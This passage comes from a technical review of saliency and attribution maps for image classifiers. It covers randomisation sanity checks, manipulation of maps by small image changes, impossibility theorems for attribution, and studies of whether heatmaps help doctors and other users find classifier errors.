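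With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many stages of randomisation, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both effects occur because these methods multiply gradients by the image. Suppose the baseline is black, one pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and another 0.05, and randomisation has made each pixel's average gradient either 1 or −1 by chance. The scores are then ±0.9 and ±0.05, so the signs are random but the bright pixel still has the larger absolute score.

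In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this by leaving out the multiplication. Without it, the integrated gradients maps for an Inception network looked random from the third stage on, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high. The signed rank correlation was near zero with or without the multiplication. They advise comparing the two versions of a map to see how much of its structure comes from the photograph.

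Structure from the photograph can also enter through the network's design. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter w, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ_kl a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl

where k and l run from −1 to 1 and a is 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones. In a uniform area, all nine units are in the same state, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Near an edge, some are active and others aren't, and the gradient differs. Even a random filter therefore traces edges. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, and they show that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier at all, produces pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

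### Making the classes compete

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed saliency maps so that they would pass these checks. They noticed that the gradient-times-input maps for a handwritten 3 showed the digit whichever class the maps were computed for, and that many pixels scored positively for several classes. Their method computes a map for every class. It keeps a pixel's positive score for the target class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. It sets all other scores to zero.

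On VGG-19, re-initialising any layer left the resulting map almost blank. This would happen even if the method had no other merit. If a random network gives each of 1,000 classes an independent score at each pixel, the target class has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the highest score and the same chance of the lowest, so the method keeps about 0.2% of the scores. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the scores kept in a trained network are on the right pixels.

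### Tasks that a random network can't imitate

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network may respond to it, and a correct map for the trained network would highlight it too. Similar maps for the two networks therefore need not indicate a fault in the method. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs that show one centred object.

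They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network should rely on something that a random one would not single out:

- The network decides whether the bottom half of a digit is missing.
- The images contain a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. One network identifies the digit and another identifies the shape, each with 99% accuracy.
- Two small ImageNet pictures appear together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

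Guided backpropagation passed all three. In the paired pictures, it highlighted only the espresso when the network had been trained on the task, but both objects when the network was random or had been trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Plain gradients gave equally accurate maps in the two-object tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. They don't show that the method is class-specific. The espresso network had learned to ignore the baboon, whereas a classifier trained to recognise both "tiger cat" and "boxer" needs features of both animals. That probably explains why Selvaraju and colleagues found nearly identical maps for those two classes.

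### Noise and surviving structure

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts with contradictory results from two tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers randomised the model's weights, but clearly better when they covered parts of the photograph with a blurred copy and compared the attribution scores with the change in the model's output.

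Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. For patches A and B from the maps before and after randomisation, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that returned random numbers would pass. Plain gradients are noisy, so their good result may partly reflect that noise.

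Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when a network is randomised from the top, because the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, so its score should stay at zero. When they randomised VGG-16 above layer 12, relevance propagation still gave low scores to a lake and to grass. When they randomised single layers in a ResNet-34, the new logits correlated with the old ones, because skip connections carry information around the altered layer.

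The argument about intact layers doesn't apply to the end of the test, when no trained layer remains and guided backpropagation's maps still look the same on ordinary photographs. The argument does weaken any ranking of methods by how much their maps change. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Even "necessary" needs qualifying, because there can be good reasons for a method's maps to change only a little.

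### Randomised vision transformers

Attention rollout by definition uses only the attention matrices, so re-initialising the final linear layer changes every logit but leaves the map unchanged. Chefer's maps and AttnLRP start from the target class's score, so the same change alters what they propagate backwards. How much their final maps change has to be measured, and results for related methods vary.

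*qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a vision transformer for medical images. Maps from a gradient-based variant of rollout kept a cosine similarity of almost 1 with the originals, although the patch rankings agreed less and the highest-scoring patches overlapped less. The network's own built-in map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963, but its rank correlation with the original was negative, and the overlap between the top tenths of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Integrated gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.628.

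Cosine similarity is misleading here because vectors of non-negative scores that vary little always point in nearly the same direction. Two unrelated maps with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.04), or 0.96. The high values therefore neither show nor rule out that the maps are independent of the weights.

Two other experiments relied on visual inspection. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of a small DeiT in four steps, which destroyed the maps its method produced. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) found that maps from another method, Grad-ECLIP, changed visibly on ViT-B/16. By contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between maps from before and after randomisation for SplitLRP,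 a variant of relevance propagation. It attributes this to propagation rules that make the final layer's weights almost irrelevant. AttnLRP uses different rules, so this result doesn't apply to it.

The choice of weights to randomise matters too. In its test on ViT-B/16, *Playing the network backward* did not randomise the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, which help determine where attention goes. If an attention-based map stays much the same in such a test, these trained matrices could be the reason.

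### Small changes to the photograph

Randomisation tests check whether the map changes when the network is changed. A map may also change when it shouldn't. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and searched for barely visible changes to a photograph that would alter the map but not the label. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in up to 300 small steps, with one of three aims: lowering the scores of the highest-scoring pixels, shifting the map's centre of mass, or moving the scores to a chosen region. In one photograph of a truck, the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

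They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. All three methods were vulnerable, though integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. Even when every colour value was moved up or down by 8 at random, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. Chance overlap would be about 2%, and the overall shape of the maps stayed largely intact under the random changes, so many of the displaced scores probably stayed on the same part of the object.

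Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, could choose the whole map. They took a photograph x, a target map h_t from an unrelated photograph, and searched for an altered photograph x̃ that minimised

‖h(x̃) − h_t‖² + γ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

where h is the attribution map, g is the network's output and γ balances the two terms. They made the map of a dog look like the map of a cat, and another map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". The method worked on VGG-16 for plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, relevance propagation and a related method, with 100 photographs for each. The label never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

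Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a saliency map can be correct for both the original and the altered photograph, because it measures the network's sensitivity at one particular image and the attack may really have changed that sensitivity. This becomes a problem when a doctor reads the map as the reason for a diagnosis, because two scans that look the same and get the same label then appear to have received it for different reasons.

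### Why curvature makes maps fragile

To first order, a small change δ to the image changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with the score S = g(w · x), where g is a curved function. If every colour value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · x changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 with 150,528 equal entries, that sum is 388, so changing each colour value by 0.01 changes w · x by 3.88.

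This example explains how tiny changes accumulate, but it doesn't produce a different map. The gradient of g(w · x) is always a multiple of w, so each pixel's share of the total stays the same, and Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total before comparing them. The pattern can change only if the network combines several directions, as ordinary networks do.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. The images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient while the output stays constant. For example, max(x₁, x₂) is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second.

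ReLUs create these corners. Dombrowski and colleagues round them off by replacing each ReLU with

softplus_β(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. They prove that, as long as the gradient doesn't come too close to zero, the direction of the gradient changes between two images on the surface by at most

|λ_max| d ≤ βCd

where λ_max is the strongest curvature, d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the weights. A smaller β therefore gives a tighter limit. The distance along a folded surface can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so photographs that look alike can still have very different maps.

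In their experiments, computing the map with softplus at β around 1 largely restored the original explanation of a manipulated photograph. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and they prove that the two methods are equivalent for a network with a single unit when SmoothGrad's noise follows a particular, nearly normal distribution. Softplus takes far less computation than SmoothGrad because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps still had some effect, though much less.

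The smoothed map, however, explains a different function. Writing max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and replacing the ReLU with softplus (β = 1) gives stable gradients of about (0.5, 0.5) at both points, but changes the output from 1 to 1.69. In a real network, the map would explain the smoothed version, although the original ReLU network classified the photograph.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

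A map can be stable and depend on the trained weights, yet still fail to answer the question someone brings to it. Suppose a classifier takes a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope just around x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(4x, 3 − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| max(x, 2 − 3x) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

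The function min(4x, 3 − 2x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Its average gradient over this interval is half of 4 plus half of −2, which is 1, so integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it the same attribution at x = 1 as the function x. Near x = 1, however, raising the input decreases the first function and increases the second. The functions x and max(x, 2 − 3x) are identical near x = 1, but their attributions are 1 and −1. Improving the integration would not help, because completeness alone determines all three attributions when there is only one input.

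Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a general result. Someone sees a feature's attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output behaves when that feature changes slightly, such as "rises" and "falls". Let the specificity be the lowest probability of correctly answering "rises" for any network that rises, and the sensitivity the lowest probability of correctly answering "falls" for any network that falls. For every complete and linear attribution method and every way of reading its scores,

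specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "falls" scores 0 and 1. No method that uses only the attribution can do better.

The proof constructs two networks with the same attribution, one whose output rises and one whose output falls. A reader who answers "falls" with probability p after seeing that attribution is right with probability p for the falling network and 1 − p for the rising one. The sensitivity is therefore at most p and the specificity at most 1 − p.

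Linearity extends the argument from one input to all the pixels of a photograph. The theorem needs linearity only for functions that are sums of separate functions of each pixel, where each pixel's attribution must depend only on its own function. Every path method meets this condition, because the integral for each pixel of such a sum depends only on that pixel's starting and ending values. The theorem therefore also covers Guided Integrated Gradients, even though its adaptive path violates linearity in general.

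### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of small changes in question. Bilodeau and colleagues regard a black baseline as far enough from any input of interest, but photographs contain many nearly black pixels, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the photograph with straight pieces elsewhere. Large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and integrated gradients does reveal their slope.

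The theorem concerns the worst case within such a class, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave like min(4x, 3 − 2x). Bilodeau and colleagues give an average result for the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope in 25 to 50% of cases if the average of xⁿ over the baselines lies between 0.5 and 1. That condition isn't enough, because with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.866, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. The claimed range holds if the baselines also average zero.

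Their experiments are more informative about real networks. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), took 20 test images and sampled ten pixels. They then varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the direction in which the output changed or an unusually strong effect. Integrated gradients and an approximation of Shapley values did about as well as guessing. So did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for random variations of the input.

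On tabular data with around ten features, those last three methods sometimes did much better than integrated gradients, so the failure on images can't come from completeness and linearity alone. One pixel usually has little effect on an image classifier, which makes both questions hard to answer with any map. The experiments don't test whether a map identifies an important region, although Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features.

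Unlike complete methods, plain gradients are guaranteed to show correctly whether the output responds to a pixel within a small enough range. The size of that range depends on the network and can't be determined from the gradient alone. The theorem doesn't affect the completeness of integrated gradients.

### Asking the network directly

For local questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network again. Suppose someone wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. They sample random values for the watermark's pixels within the range of interest, and conclude that the network uses the watermark if the output changes enough at least once. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, then n queries for a single pixel detect an effect of size ε within a range δ with probability

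1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five queries raise the chance to 92%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary independently. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues report that roughly 20,000 queries give a success rate of over 90%, which is consistent with a 0.4¹⁰ chance of success per query. By the same calculation, 20 pixels would take about 200 million queries. The formula also requires a value for L, which is rarely known for a real network. Changing the whole watermark at once takes far fewer queries but can miss effects that depend on particular combinations of pixels.

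Another response is to give up the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a reason for designing an attribution method that is neither complete nor linear. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the method, but this is no evidence that its scores can be used to answer local questions correctly.

### Rankings under correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different theorem, about feature rankings meant to hold for every network trained on the same task. When two features are strongly correlated, no such ranking can match the importance of the features in each network, stay the same after retraining, and place every pair of features in order. One trained network may rely more on feature j and another more on feature k, so a fixed ranking that puts either feature first is wrong for one of the networks.

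The proof is short, and Caraker and colleagues checked it by computer. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They propose averaging importance over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. They also mistakenly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity can't coexist. Integrated gradients satisfies both.

The theorem concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, whereas a heatmap explains one network's output for one photograph and may change after retraining. The theorem becomes relevant when someone uses one network's maps to claim that classifiers in general recognise cats by, say, the left side of the picture. If mirror images are equally common in the training data, a mirrored copy of the network is just as accurate but relies on the right side.

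The theorem applies less broadly to individual pixels. Caraker and colleagues derive conflicting networks by swapping two correlated features, but a convolutional network can't generally swap two arbitrary pixels because it applies the same filters everywhere. For neural networks, they also claim the result only where training makes one feature in a correlated group dominate the others.

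## Whether attribution maps help people find a classifier's errors

Attribution maps have exposed serious faults in accurate classifiers. In one of the best-known cases, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined how two classifiers recognised horses.

### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

Both classifiers were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 everyday photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local image features statistically. Both were accurate on classes such as "horse". The network's relevance map highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures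 had such a tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing images. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse". The Ferrari test is more convincing because damage to an image can lower a score but is unlikely to change the label from "car" to "horse".

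Researchers call this kind of reliance a Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but actually responded to the questioner's facial expressions.

Checking heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes relevance maps for many images of a class and groups similar maps, so that a person only has to interpret the groups. For "horse", it produced four groups. The maps in one highlighted a horse and rider, those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and those in the last two highlighted the tag, in upright and in wide photographs respectively.

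SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network. For "aeroplane", the network partly relied on the padding that the software adds at the borders to make each photograph square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem.

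These cases prove that maps can reveal errors, but not how often people miss errors when they use them.

### Heatmaps for doctors

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes. In the one eye they showed, the attributions fell mostly on a few spots that looked like lesions, with positive scores around their edges and negative scores inside. They suggested that such maps could help specialists trust the network and decide borderline cases.

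Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested this kind of assistance with ten ophthalmologists and 1,796 retinal images from 1,612 patients. The doctors graded images without help, with the model's predicted grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. For moderate or worse disease, the average results were:

| Assistance | Diseased eyes correctly identified | Other eyes correctly cleared |
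|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Detection improved by 9.3 points. The predicted grades accounted for 8.1 of those points, and the heatmap added the other 1.2, which is well within the margin of error.

When the doctors saw the model's grades and heatmaps, they graded patients with retinopathy more accurately (p < 0.001) but patients without it less accurately (p = 0.006). The lower accuracy may be because a heatmap can have bright spots even in eyes without retinopathy, and doctors may mistake them for lesions. Assistance also made the doctors more confident and slower, though they sped up with practice, especially with heatmaps.

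The study measured how well doctors graded eyes, not how well they caught the model's errors. Retina specialists with assistance were more accurate than the model alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. However, this result doesn't separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of seeing the model's grades.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger benefit. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. But they had already seen every scan before they saw the maps, so familiarity could explain part of both improvements. The study also had no equivalent of Sayres and colleagues' grades-only condition, so it does not show whether the radiologists needed the map or only the model's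 answer.

### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps with reference outlines drawn by two radiologists. They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, on convolutional networks that detect ten conditions or objects in chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely human experts agree.

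Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally came closest to the reference outlines, but its overlap with them was on average 24.0% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. Its highest-scoring point also fell inside the outlines 29.4% less often than theirs. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference more than the radiologists did on two conditions, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

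The maps did worst on small findings and complicated shapes. The network was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the map's highest point fell on the device in only about 36% of cases. Low resolution is probably part of the problem. Saporta and colleagues note that Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, while the X-rays are usually about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell therefore covers a square more than 140 pixels wide, which is too coarse to trace a thin tube.

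As with the map that highlights a sofa, we can't tell from poor overlap whether the network or the map is wrong. Saporta and colleagues warn that someone might reject a good network because of a bad map, and conclude that these maps aren't reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

*Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* nevertheless advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap extended beyond the edge of the tumour or was mostly blue. The advice came from comparing heatmaps for correct and incorrect predictions, so it may be useful for that network. But a classifier can also predict correctly from the surrounding area, as with Akter and colleagues' brain scans.

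### Spurious features that nobody suspects

Researchers can test whether maps reveal a known fault by building that fault into a classifier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

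They then checked that the classifier had learned to use the feature. They took images that the classifier assigned to other classes, added the feature, and measured how many moved to the class it had accompanied in training:

spurious score = P(label is c with the feature added | label was not c before)

A classifier with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the feature. One with scores below 0.1 for all three features and every class counted as normal.

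Adebayo and colleagues gave both kinds of classifier images with the hospital tag, and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A structural similarity of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
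| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also resembled the ideal map when it didn't. For plain gradients on dogs, the normal classifier's maps matched the ideal map more closely than those of the classifier that relied on the tag. Some of this similarity may come from the blank areas that any two sparse maps share. Even so, a bright tag on a heatmap was weak evidence that the classifier used the tag.

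The basic problem is that a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and someone who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two classifiers' maps for untagged images, and concluded that the maps gave no clear warning. For every method except guided backpropagation, the similarity scores were between 0.32 and 0.42, which they mostly count as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But the scores are hard to interpret, because the maps of two normal classifiers trained separately might differ just as much.

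The methods also worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. If a heatmap highlights the background, the classifier could be using the blur, the colours or the scenery.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants were told about possible spurious features and others weren't. These were the median ratings for the classifier that relied on a spurious feature:

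| Explanation | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as a tag. Only participants who had TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad made people more doubtful, as they gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4. But a 3 is neutral and wouldn't keep a faulty classifier out of use.

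*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a less negative conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanations when the spurious feature is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* instead links a prediction to regions of particular training images, and reports finding shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution maps did not reveal.

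### Predicting a classifier's answers

Someone who understands how a classifier makes decisions should be able to predict its answers to new images, including its errors. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this as a test with 1,150 people recruited online.

In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Each person saw only one type of explanation, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, made without using the classifier.

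There were three tasks:

- A classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- A classifier distinguished two plant families by their leaves, in a way that non-experts would find hard to work out.
- An ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the husky and fox tasks, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so recognising the animal wasn't enough to predict them. In the last of the three rounds, participants predicted this percentage of answers correctly:

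| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Control map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Saliency map | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Covering parts of the image | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and covering parts of the image helped significantly with huskies and wolves. Saliency maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with leaves, and none of the methods helped significantly with foxes.

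Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. When a map highlights an ear, the viewer can't tell whether the classifier is using its width, colour or pointed tip. Their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike supports this explanation. However, they compared only three tasks, and other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

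In the same study, usefulness was only weakly related to deletion test scores, and if anything the relationship was negative, so a method that does well in deletion tests won't necessarily help people understand a classifier.

The husky result is more encouraging than Adebayo and colleagues' findings, even though participants had to work out the classifier's rule for themselves. The task made the rule easier to find because every photograph had a background, so the maps could always highlight the spurious feature, and because the examples included many wrong answers. Someone who inspects only correct predictions, or only images without the spurious feature, has much less evidence of the rule.

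### Evidence from vision transformers

Saporta, Adebayo and Colin and their colleagues all studied convolutional networks, so their results may not apply to transformers. Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, tested a vision transformer that detects breast cancer cells in images of lymph nodes. An expert pathologist judged the maps by eye, and the researchers also ran deletion and insertion tests.

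| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Pathologist's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout without the identity matrix | 0.530 | Some tumour cells, but also bright spots in empty background |
| Rollout with the identity matrix | 0.441 | The same, with stronger false spots |
| Integrated gradients | 0.646 | Only some of the tumour cells |
| RISE | 0.229 | Most of the tumour, with some background |
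| ViT-Shapley | 0.187 | Clearest focus on the whole tumour |

ViT-Shapley trains a second network to estimate Shapley values for image patches. Training takes about three days, but the network can then explain all the tumour patches on a typical slide in about 14 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for RISE.

Adding the identity matrix to rollout improved its deletion score but made the map more misleading to the pathologist. Colin and colleagues also found that a better score didn't mean a more useful map. RISE and ViT-Shapley did well on both measures, although the deletion test favours methods that hide parts of the image.

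The study didn't test whether the maps helped the pathologist find the classifier's errors. The classifier's precision was only 48%, so about half of its tumour detections were wrong. Rahnfeld and colleagues suggest that adding ViT-Shapley maps to pathology reports could increase trust, but this would be harmful if doctors also trusted the incorrect detections.

The results support the earlier caution about rollout and integrated gradients, and suggest that better maps are available for transformers. They don't show whether those maps would improve on the results of Sayres, Adebayo or Colin and their colleagues. Such studies are also hard to compare because, as Eshghi and colleagues observe, researchers often measure human trust with different protocols.

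### Using a map to form a hypothesis

The copyright tag and the aeroplane padding suggest a practical way to use attribution maps. The map provides a hypothesis, and a change to the image tests it. Take the earlier example of a classifier that may have learned to output "boxer" when it detects a sofa:

1. Compute maps for many images, including ones that the classifier gets wrong, and look for regions that are often bright. Grouping the maps, as SpRAy does, makes rare patterns easier to notice.
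2. State what the classifier might be using, such as "a sofa raises the score for boxer".
3. Remove the sofa from photographs that contain one, and add a sofa to photographs without a boxer.
4. Run the classifier again and record the changes in both the label and the score.
5. Repeat the edits with another object of similar size, such as a table, to check whether editing alone causes the change.

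Suppose adding a sofa changes the label to "boxer" in 30 of 200 photographs, while adding a table does so in only 2. The sofa's spurious score is 0.15, well below Adebayo and colleagues' threshold of 0.85 for a classifier that relies on a feature, but the comparison with the table shows that the sofa affects the label. Looking only at photographs of boxers could hide this effect, because the dog alone may be enough to produce the label after the sofa is removed.

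Systematic comparisons can also help with the first step. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and uses statistical tests to compare three models' rankings across a whole dataset. This can show that a pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence in a few heatmaps. But the rankings still come from attributions, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a reason to test any such pattern by editing the image.
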